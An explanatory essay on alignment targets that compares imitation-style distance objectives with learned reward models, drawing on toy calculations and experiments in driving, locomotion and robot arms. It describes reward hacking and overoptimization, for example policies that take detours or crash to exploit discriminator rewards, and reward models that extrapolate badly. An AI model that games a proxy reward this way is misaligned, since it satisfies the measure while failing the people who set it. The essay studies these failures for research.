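# Distance to Exemplars and Learned Rewards as Alignment Targets

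## The two kinds of target and how each can be exploited

Training a machine learning system means repeatedly adjusting it so that some number goes up or down. For a chess program, that number is easy to choose. But nobody has a formula for how well a robot drives or how helpful a chatbot's answers are, so developers have to pick a number that stands in for what people want. That number, which the system is trained to maximize or minimize, is called an *alignment target*.

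Developers mostly build the target in one of two ways. They can collect good examples and train the system to resemble them. Or they can collect human judgments, train a second network to predict those judgments, and train the system to maximize the second network's score. Both methods work up to a point, but with enough training, the system can learn *exploits*, behaviors that score well on the target without being good. The two methods seem to lead to different exploits, and a short calculation shows why one might expect that.

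### Policies, rewards and exemplars

The system being trained is a *policy*, a rule that assigns a probability to each action available in a given situation. *Reinforcement learning* improves the policy by trial and error, using a number called the *reward* to grade each attempt. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) uses a thermostat as an example. The situation is the room's temperature, the actions are turning the heater on or off, and the reward is 1 when the room is within two degrees of 70°F and 0 otherwise. The policy starts by choosing actions at random. Over many attempts, training makes the actions that earned more reward more likely, until the policy turns the heater on when the room is cold and off when it is warm. When the policy is a language model, the situation is the prompt and the whole reply is a single action, which usually earns one reward at the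 end.

Some harder tasks also come with a fixed check, such as whether a program passes its unit tests. The result of such a check is called a *verifiable reward*. In their statistical survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (which shares its title with Lambert's book), Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out that these rewards carry little noise but capture a narrow notion of quality. A unit test, for example, does not measure tone or helpfulness.

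An *exemplar* is an example of good behavior, such as an expert's trajectory, a demonstration video or a reference answer. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) argues that, for robots, having an expert demonstrate preferences can be easier, more efficient or safer than writing them into a cost function, which an optimizer may then exploit in unintended ways.

### Distance objectives

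A *distance objective* is a target that a policy best satisfies by behaving as much like the exemplars as possible, under a chosen measure. Most of the difficulty is in choosing the measure. *Imitation Learning as f-Divergence Minimization* (2019) examines which objective captures similarity to an expert's demonstrations, and the field has several answers. A policy can copy the expert's action in each state, match the expert's averages on a set of features, or bring its whole distribution of states and actions close to the expert's.

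Matching an expert's behavior is attractive because it doesn't require knowing the reward. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, explains that if reward depends only on states and actions, a policy that visits the same states and takes the same actions about as often as the expert will earn about the same reward in the long run. *Of Moments and Matching* (2021) describes the process as reducing the learner's shortfall in reward relative to the expert, and for some distances the guarantee covers every reward in a family.

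Raw camera frames and raw text are hard to compare directly, so most measures first apply a *feature map*, a function that turns a state or a text into a list of numbers. For a walking robot, the list might hold joint angles and speed. For text, it is often a language model's internal activations, which Liu and colleagues list as 768 numbers for the smallest GPT-2 and 4,096 for LLaMA 7B. The measure then compares the lists, so two behaviors with the same list are at distance zero, however much they differ otherwise.

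When the things to compare are probability distributions, the usual measure is the *KL divergence*:

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) · log( P(x) / Q(x) )

The KL divergence of P from Q is zero when P and Q agree everywhere, and it grows when P puts probability on outcomes that are rare under Q. With natural logarithms, the divergence of a fair coin from a coin that lands heads 90% of the time is 0.51, while that of the biased coin from the fair one is 0.37. Because the order matters, KL divergence is not strictly a distance, as Lambert notes, though practitioners call it one.

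*Supervised fine-tuning* is the most widespread distance objective for language models, though it is rarely called one. It trains a model to predict exemplar text token by token, where a token is a word or part of one. Lambert's book shows that the KL divergence of the exemplar distribution from the policy splits into two terms. The first depends only on the exemplars, so training cannot change it, and the second is the fine-tuning loss. Lowering that loss therefore lowers the divergence by the same amount, and a model that reached the minimum would produce each reply as often as the writers of the exemplars did.

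### Reward models

Writing an ideal answer is slow, and for qualities such as politeness or creativity there may be no single ideal answer. People find it much easier to pick the better of two answers. A *reward model* is a network trained on such judgments, from humans or from another AI system, to give any output a single score.

Developers usually fit that number with the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Each output A has a score r(A), and the probability that a judge prefers A to B depends only on the gap between their scores:

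P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

A score gap of 0 gives a probability of 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Training adjusts the network to assign high probability to the choices judges made, and the loss for each comparison is the negative logarithm of that probability. If the score is a weighted sum of features, this is logistic regression on the difference between the two outputs' features.

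The formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding 100 to every score changes nothing. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, therefore warns against reading the raw score as a measure of absolute quality. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, 2024) argues that optimization needs only a correct ranking of outputs, which any increasing function of the true reward provides. This seems right, but the ranking must then be correct for every output the optimizer can reach, and the comparisons may cover only a small fraction of those outputs.

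### A worked example

Let behavior be a single number x between 0 and 10, and let its true value to people be

V(x) = −(x − 3)²

The best behavior is x = 3, where V = 0, but nobody can compute V. Developers have one exemplar at x = 2, which is good but not perfect (V = −1), and a set of comparisons between points from 0 to 2. V increases throughout this range, from −9 to −1, so judges always prefer the larger x.

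The reward model r(x) = x orders all of those pairs correctly, as do V itself and a curve that rises until x = 2 and falls just after it. Labels that record only which point is better can't distinguish these curves, and a straight line is a natural thing for a network to learn. But maximizing r over the full range gives x = 10, where the true value is −49, compared with −9 for the worst point in the comparison data.

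Minimizing the distance (x − 2)² picks x = 2, which has value −1. More training then does neither harm nor good, because the distance is already zero. Moving from 2 to 3 would make people better off but increase the distance, so a policy that minimizes the distance can never make that move.

The path to 10 matters as much as the endpoint. Suppose training slowly increases x from 2. Between 2 and 3, the learned reward correctly favors increasing x, although no comparison covered that range, and the policy becomes better than its exemplar. The true value peaks at 3. By 4 the policy has lost the whole gain, and beyond 4 it is worse than the exemplar and declines at an increasing rate. The score that training maximizes is the *proxy reward*, and the quality it stands for is the *true reward*. *Overoptimization* is the stage at which the proxy still rises while the true reward falls, which here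 is everything past 3. Lambert distinguishes this from overfitting, where a model does well on its training examples but badly on new examples of the same task. Under overoptimization, the policy does get better at what the proxy measures, but the proxy measures the wrong thing.

An obvious fix is to combine the two targets and maximize r(x) − b(x − 2)², where b is the weight on squared distance from the exemplar. The slope of this combined target is 1 − 2b(x − 2), which is zero at x = 2 + 1/(2b).

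| Target | Point it picks | True value there |
|---|---|---|
| Distance alone | 2 | −1 |
| Blend, b = 0.5 | 3 | 0 |
| Blend, b = 0.25 | 4 | −1 |
| Blend, b = 0.1 | 7 | −16 |
| Learned reward alone | 10 | −49 |

With b = 0.5, the blend lands exactly on the best point, which neither target could do alone. The blend beats plain imitation for any b above 0.25 and does worse below that. At b = 0.0625 it reaches x = 10, where blending makes effectively no difference. Picking a good b requires some knowledge of V, which developers lack.

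The blend resembles the standard recipe for language models, which maximizes the learned reward minus a multiple of the KL divergence between the policy and a reference policy. Liu and colleagues say the reference is typically the supervised fine-tuned model, so the penalty pulls the policy toward the exemplars indirectly, through a model trained on them. If the toy policy were a bell curve of standard deviation 1 centered at x, its KL divergence from the same curve centered at 2 would be (x − 2)²/2, which is the blend's penalty up to a constant.

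How loose the penalty can safely be depends on the number of comparisons used to train the reward model. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) derive a limit in a simplified model and check it by training reward models on up to 300,000 comparisons. The true gain grows roughly as the square root of the KL budget or of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, whichever is smaller. Once the KL budget exceeds that logarithm, increasing it further adds no true gain and risks overoptimization. Because the limit depends on a logarithm, going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises the maximum gain by a factor of only about 1.4.

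### A coordinate that the features omit

So far the distance objective has come off as safe and a little dull. That depends on the feature map. Give behavior a second coordinate y, so that the true value is

V(x, y) = −(x − 3)² − y²

and put the exemplar at x = 2, y = 0. Suppose the feature map keeps x and drops y. Every point with x = 2 is now at distance zero. The exemplar itself has value −1, and the point x = 2, y = 5 has value −26, and the target cannot tell them apart.

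Optimizing x in this set-up pushes y away from 0 only when keeping y at 0 makes x harder to match. Say x is where a robot puts down a cup and y is how much it spills. Moving fast gets the cup into position sooner, so training a policy on position alone, with limited time, favors fast movements that spill. In *Of myths and moonshine*, Russell (2014) stated the general pattern that optimizing an objective that depends on only some of the variables will often set the others to extreme values. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2021) proves a version of this for proxies that always increase in the attributes they include. If optimization converges, the attributes they leave out end at their minimum. The theorem applies only partly to distances, because a distance can't fall below zero. Once x matches the exemplar perfectly, sacrificing y brings no further gain.

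This happened in text generation well before reward models were common. Researchers trained translation and summarization systems using a score based on how many words their output shared with a reference text. Gehrmann (2025) recounts in *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat* that the systems learned to produce high-scoring text that was not fluent. The features captured whether the right words were present but did not capture fluency. Measures that compared meaning reduced the problem considerably, as one would expect if the feature map was at fault.

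Reward models also have omissions. In *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) trace reward hacking in general to compression, because an evaluator that reduces many human concerns to one number must give some very different behaviors the same score. In the toy example, if every compared point had y = 0, the comparisons would carry no information about y, and the learned reward could either rise or fall with y. A distance whose features included y would hold it at 0 even if nobody had thought about spilling. This is an advantage of distances, but only if the feature map is rich enough to pick up concerns that nobody listed.

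### Modest training and strong optimization

A target can work well after modest training but badly under strong optimization, or the reverse. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example in which a model chooses among three replies with probabilities 49%, 49% and 2%. Their true acceptabilities are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. A flawed reward scores them 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64, so it ranks the two common replies in the correct order but puts the rare reply, which is the worst, first.

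*Best-of-N sampling* draws N replies and keeps the one with the highest reward. In this example, a single draw has an average acceptability of 0.74. With N = 4 the average rises to 0.84, because the selected reply is usually the good common one. With N = 100 the rare reply appears in 87% of batches and is selected whenever it appears, which lowers the average to 0.47. A test at N = 4 alone would correctly show that the reward model improves the output, but would miss the decline at N = 100.

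Researchers usually measure a reward model's quality by its accuracy on held-out comparisons, which come from the kinds of output that existed before optimization. Liu and colleagues explain that the optimized policy produces outputs that were rare or absent in that data, so accuracy on the old distribution does not guarantee accuracy on the new one. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) found only a weak positive correlation between accuracy and the quality of the resulting policy. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that a reward model with perfect rankings is always optimal for best-of-N but can do worse than a less accurate one under reinforcement learning. Whether a reward model is good therefore depends on which optimizer will use it and how hard that optimizer will push.

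This rise and fall is common in practice. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) describes true performance as improving at first and then often regressing. In a medical run in *Rubric Dropout* (2026), where written grading criteria supplied the reward, true quality peaked at 31.2% near step 240 while the proxy kept rising to 72%.

### Two hypotheses

The toy example suggests that a reward model's typical weakness is extrapolation. It keeps assigning confident scores outside the region its comparisons covered, and strong optimization pushes toward high scores there. A distance objective should have two different weaknesses: it can't reward quality beyond that of its exemplars, and it doesn't measure whatever its feature map omits.

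Both are hypotheses, and a parabola chosen for the purpose cannot confirm them. Real evidence can be mixed, as an early experiment on Atari games shows. In *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019) took twelve mediocre play-throughs of each game, ranked them, and trained a reward model on the rankings. The resulting policy beat the best play-through in seven games out of eight. In Breakout it scored 221, against 32 for the best play-through, but in Hero it scored 0, against 13,235. Extrapolation produced both results. A method that imitated the same play-throughs never beat even their average, so the ceiling on imitation was hardly what limited its scores.

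Some findings would count clearly against the hypotheses, such as a learned reward that stays reliable far outside the comparisons it was trained on, or a policy that gets worse as its distance to good exemplars shrinks, even though the features include everything people care about. Experiments with simulated cars, robot arms, games and language models have stress-tested one target or the other, but seldom both together.

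## Simulated driving and walking: matching an expert's averages

Distance objectives got their best-known guarantee in work on simulated driving. In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng (2004) wrote that they could drive competently but could not confidently write down a reward function for driving well. A driver trades off following distance, speed, choice of lane, the number of lane changes and more, and a reward function needs an exact weight for each. They proposed matching a driver's averages on these features instead, which does not require specifying any weights.

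### Feature expectations

Their feature map φ turns each state into k numbers between 0 and 1, such as whether the car is in the right lane or has just hit another car. They assume that the driver's true reward is some weighted sum of these numbers, R(s) = w·φ(s), where nobody knows the weights w but their absolute values add up to at most 1. The *feature expectations* of a policy π are its expected feature totals over a drive,

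μ(π) = E[ φ(s₀) + γφ(s₁) + γ²φ(s₂) + … ]

where the discount γ, slightly below 1, makes later moments count for less. Multiplying by 1 − γ turns the totals into averages, such as the share of time spent in the right lane.

Since the reward is a weighted sum of features, the value of a policy is the same weighted sum of its feature expectations, w·μ(π). Two policies with equal feature expectations therefore have equal value for any weights.

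The algorithm searches for such a policy in rounds:

1. Average the features over the expert's demonstrations to estimate μ_E, and start with a random policy.
2. Find the weights w, of length at most 1, under which the expert beats every policy found so far by the widest margin.
3. If that margin is below a tolerance ε, stop.
4. Otherwise, use reinforcement learning to find the best policy for the reward w·φ, add it to the collection, and go back to step 2.

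Abbeel and Ng prove that the number of rounds grows only slightly faster than the number of features. The algorithm returns a collection of policies. For any reward weights, at least one of them does as well as the expert to within ε, but which one depends on the weights, so a person has to look through them and choose. Alternatively, a policy can be picked at random before each drive. With the right probabilities, the mixture's averages are within ε of the expert's.

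The mixture shows that matching an expert's averages is a weak requirement. Suppose an expert spends half of every trip in the left lane and half in the right. A driver who flips a coin before each trip and stays in the chosen lane has the same averages over many trips, although none of those trips looks like one of the expert's.

### Five ways to drive

In the simulator, the car moves at 25 meters per second, faster than all other traffic, and cannot brake. It can steer into one of three lanes or onto either shoulder, and sometimes leaving the road is the only way to avoid a crash. Fifteen features record the car's lane and its distance from the nearest car in that lane. One of the two researchers drove for two minutes in each of five styles, some deliberately terrible, and the algorithm ran for 30 rounds on each.

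| Style | Teacher's time in collision | Policy's time in collision | Distance between averages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nice: avoid cars, prefer the right lane | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.05 |
| Nasty: hit as many cars as possible | 11.7% | 13.3% | 0.19 |
| Right lane, leaving the road to avoid cars | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.05 |
| Right shoulder, returning to hit cars | 6.0% | 5.7% | 0.04 |
| Middle lane, ignoring all cars | 6.0% | 5.4% | 0.01 |

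The last column is the straight-line distance over the six features whose averages Abbeel and Ng printed, so the distance over all fifteen may be somewhat larger. They judged that the policy reproduced the style in every case. The method copied reckless driving about as well as careful driving, as one would expect, because the target doesn't include any measure of which is better.

"Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning" lists not changing lanes too often as something drivers care about, but none of the fifteen features records a lane change. A policy that swerved every second would have distance zero from a steady driver if it spent the same share of time in each lane and at each distance from other cars. Nothing in the experiment pushed the policies toward swerving, and the videos apparently looked fine, but the target would not have prevented swerving.

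### Distances as worst-case rewards

The guarantee takes one line. For any reward w·φ whose weight vector has length at most 1,

|value of π − value of the expert| = |w·(μ(π) − μ_E)| ≤ ‖w‖ · ‖μ(π) − μ_E‖ ≤ ‖μ(π) − μ_E‖

A policy whose feature expectations lie within ε of the expert's therefore loses at most ε in value. The bound is tight, because the gap in value equals the distance between the two sets of feature expectations when w points along their difference. That distance is thus the largest gap in value under any reward in the class.

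For the nasty driver, the reward that gives the full gap of 0.19 mostly favors the right lane over the middle one, because the policy and its teacher differ mainly in their use of those lanes. Under a reward for hitting cars, which was the teacher's goal, the gap is only 0.017, and the policy scores higher.

The same construction works for other classes of reward. Take any class F that contains −f whenever it contains f, and define

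d(P, Q) = the maximum over f in F of (the average of f under P − the average of f under Q)

Statisticians call this an integral probability metric. *Of Moments and Matching* applies it to the trajectories of a learner and an expert. Particular choices of F give several familiar distances.

| Rewards in the class | Resulting distance |
|---|---|
| Weighted sums of features, with weights of length at most 1 | Straight-line distance between average features |
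| Any function with values between −½ and ½ | Total variation, the largest difference in the probability of any event |
| Any function that changes no faster than the distance between states | Optimal transport cost (1-Wasserstein distance) |

The last row is the Kantorovich-Rubinstein theorem, which both *On integral probability metrics, φ-divergences and binary classification* (2009) and *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024) state. *Optimal transport* moves one set of points onto another with the smallest total distance, where each distance is weighted by the probability moved. If f changes no faster than distance, then moving a unit of probability from x to y changes the average of f by at most the distance between them. The total change is therefore at most the total weighted distance for any plan, including the optimal one. It is harder to prove that some f achieves equality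 for the optimal plan.

Suppose an expert always stops a car at a certain line and a policy always stops 2 meters past it. The transport distance between them is 2, so any reward that changes by at most 1 per meter differs by at most 2 between them. Total variation is 1, its maximum, and would still be 1 if the policy overshot by only a centimeter. Transport distance is more useful here because it shrinks as the policy stops closer to the line.

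### What the guarantee needs and what it rules out

The guarantee depends on the true reward being in the class. Suppose the stopping line is 10 centimeters short of a wall, and the reward falls by 1 between the line and the wall. That reward changes by 10 per meter, so the bound becomes ten times the transport cost. A policy that overshoots the line by 10 centimeters has a transport cost of only 0.1, but it loses the entire reward, which the bound allows.

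Abbeel and Ng show that if the true reward is a weighted sum of the features plus a leftover of at most δ in any state, feature matching incurs an extra loss proportional to δ. This is reassuring when δ is small, but δ is not small if a passenger hates lane changes.

A class large enough to guarantee that it contains the true reward needs more demonstrations. If the class contains every possible reward, a policy is at distance zero only when it exactly reproduces the expert's distribution of states and actions. Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, point out that a policy matching a finite set of demonstrations exactly would have to avoid every state that the demonstrations happened to miss. Even in small problems, a sample's averages depend partly on chance. *Minimax Optimal Online Imitation Learning via Replay Estimation* (2022) constructs a problem with two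 states and two actions in which matching those averages is not the best strategy.

The guarantee also puts a ceiling on improvement, as in the toy example. The inequality bounds the absolute value of the gap, so a policy within ε of the expert can't be more than ε *better* than the expert under any reward in the class.

A policy can get past the ceiling if we know which direction is good for each feature. Ho and Ermon describe a variant that treats every feature as a cost and minimizes the policy's worst excess over the expert on any single feature. This class of cost functions doesn't contain −f for every f, so the worst excess can fall below zero, which would make the policy better than the expert on every feature. In their walking and running tests, though, this variant never beat the expert. *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era*, a survey by Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis (2025),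 treats the ceiling as part of the definition of the field. According to the survey, imitation does not in general aim to outperform the expert, and the methods that do so add some further mechanism.

### A classifier as the worst-case reward

Ho and Ermon wanted a class of rewards that could capture complicated behavior and still work with few demonstrations. They allowed nearly any reward but added a penalty that depends on the expert's data. With the penalty they chose, finding the worst-case reward becomes an ordinary classification problem.

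The classifier is a *discriminator*, a network D(s, a) that estimates the probability that a state and action came from the expert rather than the policy. (Ho and Ermon's formulas use the opposite labels, but the method is the same.) Training alternates between updating the discriminator slightly, so that it better distinguishes the expert's behavior from the policy's, and using reinforcement learning to adjust the policy slightly, so that it earns more reward. The reward is −log(1 − D), which is higher when D is higher.

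If the expert visits a state-action pair with frequency e and the policy visits it with frequency p, the best possible discriminator outputs e/(e + p). When the policy matches the expert, this output is ½ everywhere, so the reward no longer favors any behavior over another. Ho and Ermon show that the procedure minimizes the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the two distributions. This divergence is the sum of each distribution's KL divergence from their midpoint, and it is zero only when the distributions are identical.

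Arbital's *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry* observes that Abbeel and Ng's algorithm already had this form. The "reward function" in step 2 is a classifier that separates the expert from all the policies found so far. It identifies what the latest policy still gets wrong rather than estimating what the driver wanted.

The main difference from a reward model is that a discriminator keeps training on the policy's latest behavior. A reward model usually stays fixed while the policy trains, so a behavior it overrates stays overrated. If an odd movement earns a high score from a discriminator and the policy starts to use it constantly, the discriminator soon learns that the expert doesn't move that way. This corrects only differences from the expert, and only if the reinforcement learning step uses the score as intended.

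### Learning to walk from a few demonstrations

Ho and Ermon tested the method on nine control tasks, most of them in the physics simulator MuJoCo. Their experts were policies trained on each task's true reward, and each demonstration had about 50 state-action pairs. The baselines included *behavioral cloning*, which uses supervised learning to copy the expert's action in each state, and feature matching with Abbeel and Ng's class of rewards. The table gives average true reward.

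| Body (demonstrations) | Random | Expert | Cloning | Feature matching | Discriminator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper (4) | 14 | 3,571 | 51 | 3,572 | 3,614 |
| HalfCheetah (4) | −282 | 4,463 | −494 | 734 | 4,516 |
| Ant (4) | −70 | 4,228 | 1,612 | −2,053 | 3,187 |
| Ant (25) | −70 | 4,228 | 3,236 | −5,122 | 4,133 |
| Humanoid (80) | 123 | 9,575 | 1,397 | 5,093 | 10,201 |

Cloning does badly with few demonstrations because small errors carry the body into states the expert never visited, where the policy has no examples to copy. The discriminator method suffers much less from this because it trains on whole trajectories in the simulator, so the policy can learn to return to states the expert visited.

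On the Ant task, feature matching did far worse than random movement, and worse with 25 demonstrations than with 4. The guarantee rules this out if the policy matches the expert's average features and the true reward is in the class, so at least one of those conditions failed. Ho and Ermon blame restrictive classes in general, but their scores alone don't show whether the Ant's features left out something important or training failed to match the averages.

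The discriminator method sometimes did worse than cloning. On Reacher, where an arm has to touch a target, it scored −67 with four demonstrations, compared with −11 for cloning and −43 for random movement. It also needed 25 million simulated steps of practice for most of the walking bodies and 75 million for the humanoid.

The expert's performance was approximately a ceiling. The largest clear excess was on HalfCheetah with 25 demonstrations, where the learner scored 4,840 against the expert's 4,463, about 8% more. In Breakout, the agent trained with a reward model learned from ranked Atari games exceeded its demonstrations by much more.

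### Rewards for surviving and rewards for crashing

Some of the discriminator's success had little to do with imitation. The reward −log(1 − D) is never negative, and the policy receives no more reward once an episode ends, whether because the body has fallen over or because the task is complete. The policy therefore has an incentive to keep the episode going, whatever the discriminator has learned.

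In *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) measured how much this matters by replacing the discriminator with one that always outputs 0.5, so that every step earned the same positive reward regardless of the demonstrations. On Hopper, a one-legged body whose episode ends when it falls, the policy still reached about a third of the expert's score and outperformed behavioral cloning. A good score on such a task is therefore weak evidence that the learned reward captured anything about the expert.

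On tasks that should end quickly, a policy can exploit the same bias by taking longer to finish. Kostrikov and colleagues give an example with three states, where the expert goes from the start to the middle and then to the goal. Another policy goes from the start to the middle, back to the start, to the middle again and then to the goal. The move from start to middle makes up half of both the expert's and the policy's moves, so D = ½ and the reward is 0.69. The move to the goal makes up half of the expert's moves but a quarter of the policy's, so D = ⅔ and the reward is 1.10. The move back earns zero because the expert never makes it. With a discount of 0.99, the expert's route earns 1.78 in total and the detour earns 2.44.

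Training the discriminator further does not remove the problem. Suppose the policy copied the expert perfectly, so that both of the expert's moves scored 0.69. The direct route would then earn 1.38, and a detour would earn 2.05 even if the backward move still scored zero. Reinforcement learning would therefore move the policy away from a perfect match.

This seems to contradict the theory, in which a perfect match minimizes the distance. The result differs because the theory compares complete trajectories, while the code stopped comparing when the episode ended and filled in the rest with zeros. In effect, the feature map lacked a feature for whether the episode had ended.

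Kostrikov and colleagues add an "episode over" state, mark it with an extra input to the discriminator, and let the discriminator learn a reward for it as for any other state. An expert who reaches the goal quickly spends the rest of the time in that state, so finishing early now counts as expert-like. They tested this on a simulated robot arm that had to reach a block as fast as possible. Training with the standard reward failed completely with 600 human demonstrations, but the arm learned the task quickly with the corrected reward.

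Rewards that tend to be negative cause the opposite exploit. The usual alternative, log D − log(1 − D), is negative whenever the discriminator classifies a step as more likely to come from the policy than from the expert, which is nearly always the case early in training. Each step then lowers the total reward, so the policy does best by ending the episode as soon as possible.

In a driving simulator, ending the episode means crashing or leaving the road. Konstantinidis, Sackmann and colleagues (2025) describe this as a typical outcome in *Toward Efficient and Robust Behavior Models for Multi-Agent Driving Simulation*. Their earlier system added a constant 5 to every reward, but the right constant depends on the discriminator. A more accurate discriminator gives lower scores, which weakens the incentive to stay on the road and can lead to more crashes. Their new method adjusts the constant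 during training to keep the average reward at a chosen level. This change alone cut the earlier system's vehicle collision rate from 1.09% to 0.67% on one dataset and from 1.38% to 0.70% on another. On the second dataset, the average error in final position grew from 8.5 to 9.1 meters.

As that last number shows, the constant is not neutral. Every policy would gain the same amount only if all episodes had the same length. If one car drives for 100 steps and another crashes after 10, a bonus of 5 per step gives the first car 450 more. Konstantinidis and colleagues found that raising the target level at first reduced both crashes and position errors, but past a certain point the cars stayed safe by driving less like people. The offset is a small hand-written reward for not crashing, and somebody has to decide how much it should count. *Provably Efficient Policy-Reward Co-Pretraining for Adversarial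 Imitation Learning* (2026) relies on *shaping rewards*, which change the reward but leave the difference in value between any two policies the same. It proves that learning any one of these rewards accurately is enough.

The same driving experiments show how a distance can leave out much of what matters. On the first dataset, vehicles trained by behavioral cloning ended up 11.4 meters from the real car's final position on average, only slightly farther than the 10.8 meters for the earlier discriminator system. But they collided in 14.7% of cases, compared with 1.09% for the discriminator system.

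In *On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning*, Chirra, Teoh and colleagues (2025) looked for a better formula for turning the discriminator's output into a reward. They had a language model propose 200 formulas and kept those whose policies ended up closest to the expert in transport distance. The best formula gives rewards between 0 and 1. On the game used for the search, it brought the policy 20% closer to the expert than the best existing formula, Ho and Ermon's, and it also did well on most other tasks.

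The improvement probably comes from giving less reward for bad behavior. For a state-action pair that the policy visits about seven times as often as the expert, Ho and Ermon's formula still gives 18% of the reward it gives at a perfect match, while the new one gives less than 1%. But the new formula is never negative either, so it would still reward the detour in the three-state example. The test games would not have revealed this, because staying alive is a good idea in them. For the simulated bodies, Chirra and colleagues gave every episode the same length, a common practice that removes the bias by construction. They could not do this in the games, where it hurt performance badly.

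Survival bias is well understood, but engineers often still handle it by hand. *HuMBLE* (2026), a system for humanoid locomotion, gives a constant positive reward at every time step to discourage early termination.

### Discriminators that learn the wrong difference

From the toy example, we would expect problems when a feature map leaves something out. Discriminators that use camera images have the opposite problem, because images contain a lot that is irrelevant to the task.

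Żołna, Reed and colleagues (2019), in *Task-Relevant Adversarial Imitation Learning*, trained simulated robot arms on 100 human demonstrations per task. A discriminator method scored about 165 out of 200 when the arm had to lift a red block. Its score fell to about 30 when they added two more blocks that played no part in the task. Behavioral cloning did about as well with the extra blocks as without them.

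The discriminator had memorized where the blocks were at the start of each of the 100 demonstrations. It classified any episode that started with a different arrangement as coming from the policy, however well the arm moved. Two checks support this explanation. The policy did much better when training episodes started from the arrangements in the demonstrations, so that block positions could not be used to tell the two apart. And when Żołna and colleagues tested the discriminator on 25 new human demonstrations, it classified them as coming from the policy.

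The problem gets worse as the policy improves. Early in training, the arm flails, and the discriminator can recognize it by its movements. Once the arm moves like the expert, only irrelevant differences remain, so the discriminator relies on those. The policy cannot change where the blocks started, so its score no longer depends on anything it does. As in overoptimization, improvement leads to decline, but here the reward becomes uninformative rather than favoring extreme behavior.

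The class of possible worst-case rewards is now too large. It includes rewards that reflect nobody's preferences, such as one for a certain arrangement of spare blocks, and the policy is trained against them. Shrinking the class uniformly does not help much. Żołna and colleagues tried a standard method for making the discriminator smoother, and it still failed with the extra blocks. The discriminator needs block positions to detect whether the arm is lifting the red one, so a general restriction can't remove the irrelevant information and keep the rest.

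They fix this by training the discriminator to ignore irrelevant differences. The first ten frames of an episode contain almost no task behavior, so anything that separates the expert's early frames from the policy's must be irrelevant. Whenever the discriminator classifies these frames correctly at least half the time, its training objective on them is reversed, so it unlearns the features it was using. They also end episodes early once the arm appears to be succeeding, so that success remains a sign of the expert. With both changes, the score with extra blocks rose to about 180. The method requires someone to know which part of the data contains only irrelevant differences. Early frames work well for lifting blocks but would be a poor choice for a task where the starting posture matters.

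*Regularizing Adversarial Imitation Learning Using Causal Invariance* (2023) tries to avoid that requirement with a penalty meant to favor features that generalize beyond the training set. Two papers from 2025 replace the usual discriminator. *SR-Reward* learns a reward from the demonstrations alone, with no examples of the policy's behavior, partly because training two networks against each other is unstable. *Noise-Guided Transport for Imitation Learning* still trains the policy and reward against each other. It argues that a policy behaves badly for most of its training, and that a reward learned only from good examples wastes the information in those failures.

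## Robot arms learning from one video: optimal transport rewards

Optimal transport can compare a policy with an expert without a discriminator, a second network that could learn the wrong difference between them. A program can calculate the distance between two recordings directly from a measure of how far apart any two frames are, and reinforcement learning can then reduce that distance. The method needs only one recording of an expert, which makes it attractive for teaching robot arms from video. It works well for running and walking but often fails on tasks whose steps have to come in order, such as picking up a tool before using it. Some of these failures remain even if the policy minimizes the distance perfectly.

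### From a transport plan to a reward

Suppose the learner's attempt has T frames and the demonstration has n. The *cost matrix* lists the distance c(t, j) between every learner frame t and every demonstration frame j. A *transport plan* μ divides each learner frame into shares and sends them to demonstration frames. Its *marginal constraints* require the shares leaving each learner frame to add up to 1/T and those arriving at each demonstration frame to add up to 1/n. The optimal plan μ* has the lowest total cost of all plans that meet these constraints, where the total cost is

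Σ c(t, j) · μ(t, j), summed over all t and j

The reward for step t is minus that step's part of the cost:

r(t) = −Σ c(t, j) · μ*(t, j), summed over j

Chang, Fujimoto and colleagues (2023) point out in *Imitation Learning from Observation through Optimal Transport* that these rewards add up to minus the transport cost of the whole attempt. A policy that earns more total reward is therefore closer to the demonstration.

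Say the demonstration has frames at positions 0, 1, 2 and 3 on a line, and the learner's attempt has only two frames, at 0 and 3.

| | Demo at 0 | Demo at 1 | Demo at 2 | Demo at 3 | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learner at 0 | cost 0, share ¼ | cost 1, share ¼ | cost 2, share 0 | cost 3, share 0 | −¼ |
| Learner at 3 | cost 3, share 0 | cost 2, share 0 | cost 1, share ¼ | cost 0, share ¼ | −¼ |

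The total cost is ½. If the learner stayed at 0 for both frames, each frame would exactly match one in the demonstration, but the constraints would still send half of the shares to positions 2 and 3, raising the cost to 1.5. The constraints therefore penalize a policy for staying in one expert-like state.

The same frame, at 0, earns −¼ in the first attempt and −¾ on average in the second, because the reward for a state depends on everything else in the attempt, including what happens much later. *Minimal Ingredients for Reward Assignment from Expert Demonstrations* (2025) lists this dependence as a drawback.

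The transport cost falls as the learner approaches the expert, even before the two share any state, as in the example of the car that overshoots its stopping line. Zhu, Hepburn and colleagues (2026) point out in their survey *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning* that this helps early in training, when the KL divergence can be infinite no matter how close the learner is to the expert.

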